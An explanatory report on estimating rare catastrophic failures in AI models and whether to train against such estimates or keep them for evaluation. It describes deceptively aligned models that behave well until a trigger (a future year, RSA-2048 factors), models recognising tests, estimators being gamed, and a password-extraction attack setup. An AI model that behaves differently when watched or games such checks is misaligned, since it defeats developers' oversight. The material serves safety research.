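# Whether to train AI models against estimates of rare catastrophic failure or keep those estimates for evaluation

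## Rare-failure estimates and the two ways to use them

Developers test AI models before release, mostly by running them on many inputs and counting failures. This works well for common failures but not for one that happens once in a billion uses, and some failures are so bad that even one would be too many. A rare-failure estimate is an attempt to quantify the probability of such failures before they happen. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI systems safe, call this task low probability estimation. A developer can train the model to lower the estimate, or keep the estimate for deciding whether to release the model. Training on the estimate tends to make it less trustworthy as a test, so the developer has to choose between the two uses.

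Suppose a model fails catastrophically on one query in a billion. A developer who runs 100,000 tests has about a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing the failure even once. If the same model handles a billion queries a day, the failure occurs once a day on average. ChatGPT exceeded that volume by mid-2025, when people sent it about 2.5 billion messages a day, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

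If n independent tests produce no failures, the developer can rule out failure rates above roughly 3/n with 95% confidence. OpenAI used the same figure when it regenerated the last reply in roughly 100,000 public chatbot conversations. A run of that size has a 95% chance of catching a failure at least once if the failure's true rate is about 0.003%, or 3 in 100,000. At a billion queries a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean some 30,000 failures a day. Lowering the limit to 10⁻⁹ would take about three billion tests without a failure.

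### The quantity and its three parts

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the quantity as

P(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from D.

The model M runs on an input x drawn from the input distribution D, and the catastrophe detector C returns 1 if the output M(x) is catastrophic and 0 otherwise. The quantity to estimate is the probability that C returns 1. Wu and Hilton point out that when this probability is below about 1/n, the average of C's results over n samples is almost always exactly zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

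*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), gives the standard illustration. An engineer gives a project description, x, to a hypothetical powerful AI engineering assistant, M, which suggests an action, M(x). Its owners want it to help with many projects but never to suggest something like building a doomsday device. ARC reserves "catastrophic" for behaviour that must never occur in the real world. The destruction of all life on Earth meets this definition, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian does not, bad as that is.

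C is the program or model that labels each suggested action. ARC assumes that C has a reasonable chance of catching each catastrophe and that some useful assistant never triggers C. It also assumes that running C on every output after release would take too much compute, since otherwise the owners could use C to filter the assistant's suggestions. ARC concedes that it does not know how to build a detector that meets the first two assumptions. Its default plan is to use a weaker but trusted model as C. This model would have more time per action than M had, could question M and run its own experiments, and would flag anything it did not understand. A catastrophe that C has no chance of recognising adds nothing to the probability, however good the estimator. For less exotic failures, C can be simple. Wu and Hilton suggest formalising "M writes buggy code" by showing the code to GPT-4, asking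 whether it contains bugs, and checking whether the answer ends in yes.

D is the stated source of inputs, and without it there is no number to estimate. It might be a sample of real traffic, the output of a text generator, or a red team, meaning people or programs that hunt for inputs on which the model fails. ARC proposes treating the red team's whole procedure as a distribution, so that the quantity becomes the probability that the team's next attempt succeeds. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often language models produce extremely long or repetitive output. Their estimates varied substantially with the prompt distribution as well as with the model. They advise treating the results as controlled reference measures, not forecasts of what happens in deployment.

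Most chatbots choose their words partly at random, so the same x can lead to different outputs. The definition still applies because, as Hilton (2025) notes in *Low probability estimation*, the random bits can be treated as an extra part of the input. In practice, this randomness means that checking only one reply per prompt misses failures. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them when it produced one reply per request, always choosing the most likely next word. When the researchers sampled 10,000 replies per request, 74% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer.

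### Why testing and adversarial training miss rare failures

Running more tests would only partly fix ordinary testing, which has weaknesses besides sample size. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in OpenAI's paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe test suites that are too narrow to cover what users will do, and prompts that evaluators picked because they cause trouble. The failure rate on such prompts is a poor guide to the rate in use. Models also sometimes infer that they are being tested and behave differently. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 classified traditional test material as an evaluation almost 100% of the time, against 5.4% for real traffic. OpenAI's remedy is to replay recent user conversations and let the new model write the next reply, and GPT-5.2 classified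 these replays as evaluations 5.1% of the time. This method still relies on counting failures, and OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. OpenAI adds that a million-sample run would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations.

In adversarial training, a red team searches for inputs on which M behaves catastrophically, the developer trains M until it behaves well on those inputs, and the search starts again. This can fix only the failures that the search finds. Users may enter inputs that the red team never considered, and an attacker may search with more resources than the red team had. Wu and Hilton add that protection against one search method generally transfers poorly to another. Each successful round also makes the next one harder, because the remaining failures are those that the search did not reach. ARC expects that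 finding even one more could eventually take more computing power than anyone has. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes safety training in general as pushing undesirable responses into the tails of the distribution, where testers are least likely to see them but heavy use will still produce them. A search that finds nothing also doesn't give a probability of failure, because the failure may be gone or the team may have looked in the wrong place.

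The hardest case is a model that behaves well only while it thinks it is being tested. ARC calls such a malign system "deceptively aligned". In Hilton's toy example, the model checks each input for signs of the current year. It does exactly what its developers want before 2032 and something else from then on. To catch this in testing, someone would need an input that convincingly appears to come from 2032, and a capable model would probably notice inconsistencies in doctored newspaper articles.

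Estimation makes the tester's job easier, at least in principle. Nobody knows who will be president in 2032, so the tester randomises the name and the other details that nobody can know. With some tiny probability, this produces a set of articles that would convince the model. An estimator that works from the model's internal structure might detect the danger without anyone producing those articles. ARC argues that such an estimate could be rough and still be useful. A harmless assistant does not come up with a plan for a doomsday device by accident, whereas a deceptive one will occasionally mistake a test for a real opportunity, so their failure probabilities should be far apart even if both are tiny.

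The argument works only if D gives the trigger a non-negligible probability. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, illustrates this problem in *Low Probability Estimation* with an example from ARC's founder, Paul Christiano. In the example, a model behaves perfectly until it reads the prime factors of RSA-2048, a number nobody can currently factor. Any distribution that people can construct now gives the correct factors an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate of the model's failure rate would be astronomically small. ARC acknowledges this limitation. Detecting deceptive models is therefore more a reason to want rare-failure estimates than something they can already do. Wu and Hilton tested estimators on single-word outputs from very small models.

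### A number to lower and a number to believe

Adversarial training fails when nobody can find a bad input, and training on the estimate looks attractive in those cases. Wu and Hilton observe that if the estimate is a differentiable function of the model's parameters, gradient descent, the standard training procedure, can lower it directly by adjusting the parameters in small steps. ARC sketches the process as a contest between choosing the input distribution with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe and training M to lower that estimate. If the estimate responds to the structure in the model that would cause the failure, training might remove that structure before anyone has seen it cause one.

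A developer can also use the estimate to decide whether to release the model, without training against it. OpenAI already uses failure rates from replayed conversations to inform decisions about mitigations and deployment, and a rare-failure estimate would extend this practice to failures too rare for replay to measure. The size of the estimate matters for this use. At a billion queries a day, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per query means a catastrophe a day, while 10⁻¹³ means one about every 27 years. If an estimate is wrong by a factor of ten thousand, a developer could mistake one for the other.

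According to Matolcsi, estimates used in a safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy) have to be real probabilities of catastrophe, and the input distribution D has to resemble what the model will actually encounter. For training, developers can instead "just treat them as a number you can make go down". D can then be as artificial as the developer likes, provided it brings out the failure. An attacker proposes distributions on which the estimate is relatively high, and training lowers the estimate on each of them.

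Matolcsi is pessimistic about estimating real probabilities, because they depend on correlations in the world that studying the model won't reveal. He finds training against the estimates more promising, and thinks empirical work with much simpler tools than ARC has in mind could be fairly useful. But he has doubts about ARC's more ambitious version. One is that the estimate must be very reliable on the attacker's distributions, or training against it could lead to "dangerous Goodharting". Another is that a developer who wants a worst-case guarantee will eventually need the estimates to match real probabilities. Both uses therefore need some accuracy, though their requirements differ.

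### Goodhart's law and three answers to it

The word refers to Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart. A measure that closely tracks a goal tends to stop tracking it once people optimise the measure. For example, a school whose budget depends on exam results can raise them by teaching better or by drilling its pupils on past papers. The results were decent evidence of good teaching before the budget depended on them, but an inspector who sees only the results can no longer tell which the school has done.

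A rare-failure estimate is open to the same problem, because it equals the true failure probability multiplied by some error, and training on it rewards any change to the model that shrinks the product. If training lowers the estimate from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻¹⁰, the true probability may have fallen a thousandfold, or it may be unchanged and the estimator may now understate it by a factor of a thousand. The second outcome counts as gaming whether or not the model intends it. At a billion queries a day, the model would fail about once every ten days in the first case and a hundred times a day in the second. With most measures, a developer could tell which had happened by checking the real quantity directly, but here 100,000 tests would almost certainly show no failures in either case. Even if the estimator was accurate to within a factor of ten on models that nobody had trained against it, that is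 weak evidence about a model whose training rewarded the estimator's errors.

The two uses compete because each round of training on the estimate weakens the grounds for believing it at release, while leaving it out of training gives up a possible way to remove the failure. How fast those grounds weaken is an empirical question, and it depends on how hard the developer optimises. Selecting models by their estimates, which Hilton describes as a way to find models that do not cause the catastrophe, is also optimisation. A developer who trains fifty models and releases the one with the lowest estimate has optimised against the estimate to some degree, even if no gradient step used it.

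A developer can train on the estimate, usually by penalty training, which adds the estimate to the score that training reduces. The estimate is then no longer independent evidence, so the developer looks elsewhere for assurance. A developer can instead keep the estimate out of training and use it only for evaluation. In this procedure, called retrain-and-test in this report, the developer rejects a finished model that does badly and trains another in a different way. A developer with more than one estimator can do both, using a trained-against estimator to shape the model and a held-out estimator to audit it. The held-out estimator's output does not influence the training or the choice of model. This arrangement works only to the extent that the two estimators make different mistakes.

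## How accurate the estimates are and what each use needs

An estimator's errors depend on how it compensates for the lack of observed failures. Importance sampling samples inputs that make failures more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Activation extrapolation uses ordinary inputs that cause no failures and infers the probability of failure from the model's internal values. Wu and Hilton compared the two methods on very small language models, where they could check estimates down to about one in a billion. Researchers have since studied larger models and more realistic failures, but have checked estimates only down to roughly one in ten thousand.

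### Importance sampling

Suppose the input distribution D produces each input x with probability p(x), and failures under D are too rare to see. The developer picks a second distribution, q, that favours inputs likely to cause the failure, and samples from q instead. Each failure then counts in proportion to how common its input really is:

P(C(M(x)) = 1 for x from D) = E[ (p(x) / q(x)) × C(M(x)) ], for x drawn from q,

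where E stands for the average. For example, suppose every failing input is ten million times as likely under q as under D, and 100 of 1,000 inputs from q make the model fail. Each failure has a weight of 10⁻⁷, so the estimate is 100 × 10⁻⁷ / 1,000, or 10⁻⁸. Ordinary sampling would need about a hundred million inputs to see one such failure.

The estimate is correct on average for any q that gives every failing input some chance of appearing, but a single run can still be badly wrong. If q often produces one kind of failure and rarely produces another, most runs will miss the second kind and return an estimate that is too low, with no sign that anything is missing.

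Wu and Hilton built q in two ways. Independent Token Gradient Importance Sampling (ITGIS) finds, separately for each position in the input, which tokens (words or fragments of words) push the model towards the target output, and makes those tokens more common. Metropolis–Hastings Importance Sampling (MHIS) takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time and favouring changes that raise the target's score. MHIS can therefore find combinations of tokens that ITGIS would miss, for example when a model produces the target output only if the last two tokens match.

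Both methods have to find inputs that cause the failure, as adversarial training does. ARC's *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models* describes a model for which this is hopeless. The model outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit string from which nobody can work back to an input. Importance sampling would never find an input that produces a particular string, but anyone who treats the hash as random can estimate that string's probability at about 2⁻²⁵⁶.

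### Activation extrapolation

Gaussian Logit Difference (GLD), the simpler of Wu and Hilton's two extrapolation methods, uses the scores a language model gives every token in its vocabulary before it picks the highest. For each input, GLD records the gap between the target token's score and the highest score. It then fits a bell curve to these gaps and calculates the probability of a gap of zero. If the average gap is six times the standard deviation, the estimated probability is about 10⁻⁹. The samples cannot confirm that the gaps still follow the curve that far from the average.

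Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD) starts one step earlier, with the list of internal values from which the model computes its scores. It splits each list into a component a, along one direction that matters especially for the target token, and a remainder b. Running the model on n inputs gives n versions of a and n of b. If the two parts are independent, any a could have occurred with any b, so QLD combines them into n² synthetic samples and calculates what fraction would make the model output the target. With this method, 65,536 real runs give about 4.3 billion synthetic samples, enough to register a probability near 10⁻⁹ without finding an input that causes the output.

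QLD works well only if a and b are independent and contribute about equally to the output. The method guarantees only that they are uncorrelated, and two uncorrelated quantities can still reach their extremes together. If the output depends on a alone, recombining the parts is no better than ordinary sampling. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD far more samples than it normally uses, its accuracy improved but levelled off below that of importance sampling. More samples would have made up for unequal contributions, so they attribute the remaining gap to the independence assumption.

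### How the methods compared

Wu and Hilton used three transformers, the standard type of language model, with one, two and four layers. They defined eight input distributions, including random hexadecimal characters, Python code and English words, with each token drawn independently. For almost every combination of model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens that the model outputs with a probability between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They found the true probabilities by running each model on 2³² random inputs (about 4.3 billion). They limited each estimator to roughly 2¹⁶ runs (about 65,000), which is too few for most of the targets to appear even once under naive sampling.

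The score for an estimate e of a true probability t is t/e − ln(t/e) − 1, which is zero for a perfect estimate. It penalizes underestimates more than overestimates, which suits safety work. An estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7. The table gives the average score over the eight distributions, and lower is better.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
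|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess (equivalent to naive sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| GLD | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| ITGIS | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| MHIS | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling beat extrapolation at every model size, and both beat naive sampling, though the extrapolation method GLD did so only barely. QLD's lead over a constant guess shrank as the models grew. This is discouraging for its use on large models, but three tiny models are weak evidence of a trend. ARC notes that more advanced sampling methods exist and might have done better, but it did not implement them because it was more interested in extrapolation.

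A second set of scores, based on the logarithm of the error, is easier to interpret. On the four-layer model, MHIS was typically off by a factor of about five, compared with about fourteen for the constant guess. The factor for MHIS ranged from under three on one input distribution to over ten on another. The values treated as true are also imprecise for the rarest outputs, because an output with a probability of 10⁻⁹ appears only about four times in 4.3 billion runs.

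These scores make the estimators look more accurate than they are, because Wu and Hilton corrected the estimates before scoring them. The methods often returned exactly zero, which the formula cannot handle, so the researchers replaced each raw estimate x with axᶜ + b. They fitted a, b and c to the true probabilities, separately for each method and input distribution. To avoid rewarding overfitting, they scored each token with a correction fitted to the other tokens.

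A developer facing a real rare failure cannot fit this correction, because doing so requires the probabilities that the estimator is supposed to supply. The developer could instead fit it on more common failures and assume that it carries over to rarer ones. The experiment is somewhat encouraging here, since the researchers tuned one setting of the importance samplers on outputs with probabilities between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻³ and then used it on the rarer targets. They did not test whether the correction itself would carry over.

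A correction is fitted to an estimator's errors on a particular model. Training changes the model, so the estimator may err differently and even a good correction may no longer work. Refitting it in the same way would take another 4.3 billion runs each time.

### Larger models and more realistic failures

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to a model's replies instead of its inputs. They kept the request fixed and estimated how often the reply would be harmful. In place of q they used an unsafe version of the same model. They made it by adding to the model's internal values a vector that shifts it from refusing towards complying. They weighted each harmful reply by how likely the original model was to produce it. On the harmful requests described earlier, estimates from 1,000 replies generally agreed with counts from 10,000 ordinary replies. For probabilities near 10⁻⁴, 500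 replies were enough.

This comparison left out the rarest cases, the requests for which none of the 10,000 ordinary replies was harmful. The method still produces estimates for them. For Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, it estimated a 5 × 10⁻¹² chance of a harmful answer to a question about making someone feel inferior because of their gender, which is far too small to check with 10,000 replies. One of 25 rewordings of the question raised the estimate to 1.5 × 10⁻³. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk when many people ask the question in their own words. The researchers got better forecasts by combining the estimates for 30% of the reworded requests, which reliably predicted the worst-case risk on the other 70%.

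Eshra and colleagues estimated rare behaviour in stages, without access to a model's internals. In one run, they estimated the probability that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce at least 20,000 tokens in response to a prompt from their artificial distribution. The longest tenth of the first 1,000 responses had at least 878 tokens. They then generated more prompts whose responses met that threshold, and the longest tenth of this second group had at least 1,719 tokens. The longest tenth of a third group had at least 8,118, and about a third of the fourth group reached 20,000. Multiplying 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 by about a third gives the estimate of 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. The run used 3,700 queries.

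The researchers checked the method against direct sampling in four cases, with five runs in each, and in all four the average estimate fell within the 95% confidence interval. They claim accuracy only for the range these checks cover. Changing the small model that generates the prompts altered some estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. The method also needs a behaviour that varies by degree, such as length. A catastrophe detector that returns only 0 or 1 gives no intermediate values, so a developer would first need a score for how close a harmless output came to catastrophe.

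A third approach extrapolates from the worst results in an ordinary test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures*, analysed a forecasting method that Erik Jones and colleagues published in 2025. The method gives every test input a risk score and takes the ten highest. It then plots the logarithm of the share of inputs above each score, fits a straight line, and extends the line to the number of inputs expected after release. Schwarzer and Niekum show that the forecast is usually too high, which is safer than too low. It can be too low when the inputs after release include a rare and dangerous kind that the test missed.

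They demonstrated this with a small language model instructed to keep a password secret. Most prompts were moderately difficult attempts to extract the password, and a few were attacks optimised against the model. In an illustrative example from a simpler version of the game, the forecast for the worst prompt corresponds to a 35% chance of a leak, but the actual chance was about 93%. This situation matters most for catastrophic failures, because a failure with its own unusual trigger may not show up in the ten highest scores.

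Schwarzer and Niekum then trained the model to make the forecast more accurate. At first, training often made failures more predictable by making them worse, so they blocked any change that would raise the risk score of an individual prompt. With this safeguard, the squared forecast error fell about sixtyfold on passwords kept out of training. An estimate's accuracy therefore depends partly on the model, and training can change it.

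### ARC's matching sampling principle

ARC hopes to estimate much smaller probabilities by understanding the model's structure. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a catastrophe detector that fires only when three conditions are all true, each of which holds for one output in a million. If the structure of the model and the inputs shows that the conditions are independent, their probabilities multiply to give a 10⁻¹⁸ probability of catastrophe. Sampling the catastrophe directly would take about 10¹⁸ trials, whereas estimating the three conditions separately takes roughly three million in total.

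Real networks won't divide so neatly, so ARC wants an algorithm that can exploit any structure, including structure too complicated for people to follow. Its matching sampling principle is a conjecture that such algorithms exist. In outline, the conjecture is that every network has an explanation of its structure that is roughly no longer than the network itself, and that an estimator given this explanation and enough time to run the network n times should do at least as well as averaging n random samples. The full version requires the estimator to answer questions chosen at random from a large family, so that the explanation can't simply contain the answer.

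The estimator must also deduce its answer. Suppose it runs a network on 100 inputs and gets an output of 1 every time. A sampling method would conclude that the average output is close to 1. ARC's estimator could draw that conclusion only if the explanation gave a reason for the pattern. Otherwise it would count the 100 inputs it had checked and assume nothing about the rest.

An estimator that was only as accurate as sampling could not measure rare failures. For a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ and a budget of 65,536 runs, the typical error of naive sampling is about 120 times the probability, so an estimator that always returned zero would have a smaller error. ARC expects that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do much better on highly structured networks, such as trained ones. The prospect of useful rare-failure estimates depends on that expectation.

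ARC reports an algorithm that competes with sampling on simple networks with random weights, though the proof is still in progress. It also reports partial progress on two-layer networks in which only the second layer has been trained. ARC has since launched a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve its algorithms for random networks. This work is still far from estimating how often a language model would do something catastrophic.

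### The accuracy that evaluation and training need

For evaluation, a developer has one finished model and needs the level of the estimate to be about right. A fivefold error, like that of MHIS on the four-layer model, would not change the release decision if the estimate were a thousand times below the acceptable limit, but it could easily do so if the estimate were half the limit. Overestimates can lead the developer to reject a safe model, while underestimates can lead it to release a dangerous one, so a method that reliably overestimates is still useful.

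A developer who wants to know which of several failures deserves attention first can use estimates that are all a hundred times too high, because the shared error doesn't change their order. Wu and Hilton tested the kind of accuracy needed for evaluation by comparing estimates with true probabilities for many outputs of a fixed model. Because a developer evaluates the finished model only occasionally, they can also repeat the estimate or run several estimators.

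An estimate is useful for training if r, the ratio of the estimate to the true probability, stays constant; the size of r hardly matters. If r is always 1,000, the estimate is useless for deciding on release but ideal for training, because the estimate and the true probability always fall by the same proportion. If r varies from model to model, even a fairly accurate estimator can mislead. If a training step lowers the estimate by 1%, for example, a 1% fall in r would account for the whole change, and no estimator described here comes close to 1% accuracy.

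Training needs the estimate to move in the right direction, step after step, on models that did not exist when anyone last checked the estimator. Random noise is a smaller problem than consistent bias, because noise tends to average out over many steps while bias adds up. Estimates of zero are useless for training because they leave nothing to lower, and Wu and Hilton's methods often returned zero.

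There is little evidence on this kind of accuracy. Wu and Hilton, Angell and colleagues, and Eshra and colleagues all checked their estimates on fixed models. Schwarzer and Niekum compared a forecast with the outcome before and after training, but they trained the model to make the forecast accurate, not simply to lower it. A direct test would check whether the estimate and the true probability rise and fall together across versions of one model saved during training. Wu and Hilton's transformers are small enough for someone to try this by brute force.

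### Doubts about whether useful accuracy is possible

Matolcsi's biggest worry in *Low Probability Estimation* is that neither kind of accuracy is attainable for failures that matter. His example is the probability that ChatGPT, given ten random words from a dictionary, writes at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". A story can reach that ending in so many unlikely ways that he doesn't see how to add them up. If ChatGPT can search the web while it writes, the probability also depends on what it finds.

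His second example uses the same arithmetic as ARC's three conditions. Suppose a model behaves catastrophically when a prompt is extremely untrue, unnecessary and unkind, and each property appears in two of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the properties are independent, the probability of all three is 8 × 10⁻¹². If they always occur together, it is 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is 25 million times higher. The correct figure depends on how strongly the properties are correlated in the prompts people write.

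According to Matolcsi, ARC replies that the estimates only need to be as accurate as the probabilities the model itself has learned. If the model has learned that unkind prompts also tend to be untrue, that correlation is in its parameters, so a good explanation should capture it. The estimator doesn't need to account for a correlation the model hasn't learned. This standard could be much easier to meet than absolute precision, particularly for a deceptive model waiting for a signal, since such a model needs some estimate of how likely the signal is to plan around it.

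Matolcsi considers the position reasonable but doubts that it helps. After a year at ARC, he still could not explain what it means for a model to "know" a probability that it never explicitly considers. The meaning is clearer for a deceptive model that does consider the probability while planning, but extracting that number is like extracting any other belief that a model might conceal, a problem that ARC already calls Eliciting Latent Knowledge and has not solved. He doesn't see how estimating probabilities over a distribution of inputs would help extract a number that the model considers in the one instance where it is making its plan.

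The reply is weaker still for accidental failures. In Matolcsi's view, a model that occasionally becomes hostile after an odd prompt has probably never represented how often that will happen, so matching the information in the model would not help the developer. For now, developers are left with methods that have to find examples of the failure, or extrapolations that nobody can check at the probabilities where developers would need them.

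## Training a model to lower its estimated failure probability

Penalty training favours models that have a low estimate and still do their job, but the developer has to decide which inputs the estimate should cover. ARC proposes letting an attacker, which can be a person or a program, keep choosing the inputs on which the model looks worst. The procedure goes like this:

1. The developer chooses the catastrophe detector C. ARC assumes that C is itself a neural network, so that M and C together form one larger network that outputs 0 or 1.
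2. The attacker searches a permitted family of input distributions for the D with the highest estimated probability of catastrophe.
3. The estimator computes the estimate for the current model on that D.
4. The developer adjusts the model's parameters slightly to lower the estimate while keeping its task performance.
5. The attacker searches for a new D, because the changed model may now be weakest somewhere else. The rounds continue until the attacker can't find a D with an estimate above a chosen level.

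Written as a single objective, the developer looks for the parameters θ that achieve

min over θ of [ L(θ) + λ × max over D of g(P̂(θ, D)) ].

L is the ordinary task loss and P̂ is the estimate. g turns the estimate into a penalty, and λ sets the penalty's weight. Without L, a model could minimize the objective by refusing every request.

In ordinary adversarial training, the attacker has to produce specific inputs. Here it produces a distribution D, which can give catastrophic inputs a small probability without anyone knowing what they are. This only helps if D is broad. If D is a finite list of inputs, the estimate is just the share of them that trigger C, so the attacker still has to find a catastrophic input to include.

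D can also be too broad. ARC notes that the uniform distribution over all inputs includes every catastrophic input, but most of its samples would look nothing like real use. ARC's rough ideas for a more realistic distribution are to add noise to the training inputs or have another AI system modify them. Either way, the attacker has to describe a realistic and dangerous distribution without having seen an example of the danger, which may be as hard as the estimation itself.

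Step 3 still needs an estimator that does better than counting failures in a sample, because a failure can be extremely rare even under a well-chosen D. *Where did D go?*, a commentary on ARC's research, gives the example of a one-in-a-quintillion failure.

### ARC's Gaussian version

ARC illustrates the procedure with multivariate Gaussian distributions. A multivariate Gaussian is fully described by its mean (a list of averages) and its covariance (a table of how the values vary together). The attacker's D is a Gaussian over the model's inputs. The estimator calculates the mean and covariance of the values the first layer would produce from these inputs, and treats those values as Gaussian too, although they usually aren't. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the output of C, where it calculates the probability of a 1.

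Suppose C fires when a final score exceeds 6, and the estimator predicts that the score has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the estimated probability of catastrophe is about 10⁻⁹. The attacker adjusts the mean and covariance of the inputs until the predicted mean of the score rises to 2. The threshold is now four standard deviations away, and the estimate is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. Training changes the model's weights until the threshold is six standard deviations away on these inputs as well, and the attacker tries again. Neither step requires anyone to produce an input that causes a catastrophe.

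The example is much simpler than a language model, whose inputs are tokens. A Gaussian would have to model the vectors that represent those tokens, and most vectors drawn from it would not correspond to any actual text. ARC itself considers layer-by-layer modelling fundamentally flawed, partly because it discards information about how earlier layers computed their values and so misses correlations between layers.

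### Linear and logarithmic penalties

The simplest penalty is the estimate multiplied by λ. If λ measures the harm from a catastrophe, this linear penalty is the expected harm. But it is awkward for training when the estimate is tiny. Halving an estimate of 10⁻⁹ lowers the penalty by only 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ (before multiplying by λ), which will be negligible compared with ordinary changes in the task loss.

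A developer could compensate by setting λ to a billion, but no single λ suits both very small estimates and larger ones. If the attacker found a distribution with an estimate of 10⁻³, the penalty would be a million, and training would reduce it at the expense of everything else.

Penalizing the natural logarithm of the estimate avoids this problem because the logarithm responds to proportional changes. Halving the estimate lowers its logarithm by about 0.69 at any starting point. The logarithm's gradient is the estimate's gradient divided by the estimate, so at an estimate of 10⁻⁹ it is a billion times larger than the gradient under the linear penalty.

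The same property is a problem when the estimate is already very low. Reducing it from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻¹⁸ earns the same reward, about 13.8, as reducing it from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁹. At a billion queries a day, the first reduction prevents at most one catastrophe every few years, while the second prevents a million a day. If nobody has shown that the estimator is accurate enough to distinguish 10⁻¹² from 10⁻¹⁸, the reward may reflect only a change in the estimator's error.

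The penalty therefore needs a stopping threshold, τ, below which lowering the estimate further does not reduce the penalty. One such penalty is ln(max(P̂, τ)). The table shows how much each penalty falls when the estimate halves, with τ set at 10⁻¹⁰.

| Fall in the estimate | Linear | Logarithmic | Logarithmic with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 5 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10⁻⁹ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.69 | 0.69 |
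| 10⁻¹⁵ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.69 | 0 |

The threshold should be no lower than the smallest probability at which someone has checked the estimator. Wu and Hilton checked theirs down to about 10⁻⁹. If the developer needs a failure probability of 10⁻¹³, training against an estimator checked only to 10⁻⁹ can't bring the model all the way to that level, and a lower threshold would only hide the gap. A threshold also keeps the penalty finite when the estimate is exactly zero.

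### Why importance sampling leads back to adversarial training

What penalty training can fix depends on the estimator. With importance sampling, the attacker draws inputs x from a distribution q that favours failures, and the model produces an output y for each. Let π(y | x) be the probability that the model gives output y to input x. The slope of the estimate with respect to the model's parameters is then the average of

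(p(x) / q(x)) × C(y) × (slope of ln π(y | x)).

C(y) is 0 for every harmless output, so only the failures that the sampling found contribute terms. Gradient descent makes the model less likely to repeat each of these failures on the input that produced it. This is adversarial training with a weight on each failure. Wu and Hilton also conclude that, for an importance sampling method, lowering the estimate amounts to finding inputs that cause the failure and training on them.

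The weights help by concentrating training on the failures that are most likely under D. But if the search finds no failures, every term is zero and the model doesn't change. Training with importance sampling therefore has the same main weakness as adversarial training, however good the penalty function is.

*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues, 2025) tested a method close to this one. The method is meant to address a weakness of ordinary reinforcement learning, which trains a model by making outputs that score badly less likely. This training directly lowers a bad output's probability only when the model happens to produce that output. As the model improves, this happens less often, so the worst outputs get fewer corrections.

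Their method, RePULSe, trains a second language model alongside the first to produce outputs that score badly but that the first model might give. Training then makes the first model less likely to produce them, while the usual reinforcement learning maintains its average score. RePULSe never computes a failure probability, but the formula above implies that, for a single prompt, sampling failures in proportion to how often the model would produce them and lowering their log-probability is the same as following the slope of the logarithmic penalty. The version the researchers tested replaces the sharp line between failure and success with a weight that grows as the score falls.

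In a toy experiment, the researchers trained DistilGPT2, a very small language model, on the single prompt "This man is a" and limited its replies to two tokens, which let them calculate the exact probability of a reply containing a word from a list of mostly swear words. Standard reinforcement learning lowered this probability quickly at first and then barely at all. RePULSe kept lowering it and ended far lower, with almost the same average score. The training score came from a toxicity classifier and the final measurement from the separate word list, so the improvement extended beyond the classifier's scores.

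The evidence from larger models is weaker. Zhao and colleagues tested RePULSe on models with 135 million and one billion parameters. When they aimed for few bad outputs, it generally gave a better trade-off between average performance and bad outputs than standard training, even with half as many updates to the main model, because the second model used the rest of the sampling budget. But they defined a bad output as one that scored below a cut-off on the same reward model they used for training. They also counted bad outputs by ordinary sampling, with 50,000 replies for the smaller model and 10,000 for the larger, so the results can't show whether much rarer outputs became more or less common. When they loosened the constraint that keeps the model close to its original version, standard training with the full number of updates did better. They also expect that a model that starts out with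 few bad outputs may give the second model too little to learn from, and a model that fails catastrophically only on rare occasions is an extreme case.

RePULSe searches over a model's outputs, while the developer chooses the prompts. It can make the model's responses to a known dangerous prompt safer, but it won't reveal that a harmless-looking prompt contains a trigger.

### Reaching failures that no search finds

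Activation extrapolation gets its training signal from ordinary inputs. With Gaussian Logit Difference, for instance, the average and spread of the score gap change smoothly as the model's parameters change. Training on only harmless samples could widen the average gap from five standard deviations to seven, which would lower the estimated failure probability from about 3 × 10⁻⁷ to about 10⁻¹².

Wu and Hilton remain interested in extrapolation, even though it was less accurate than importance sampling in their tests, because it doesn't correspond to any method of searching for bad inputs. Training on it might therefore remove failures that adversarial training can't. They proposed this use but did not train a model to test it.

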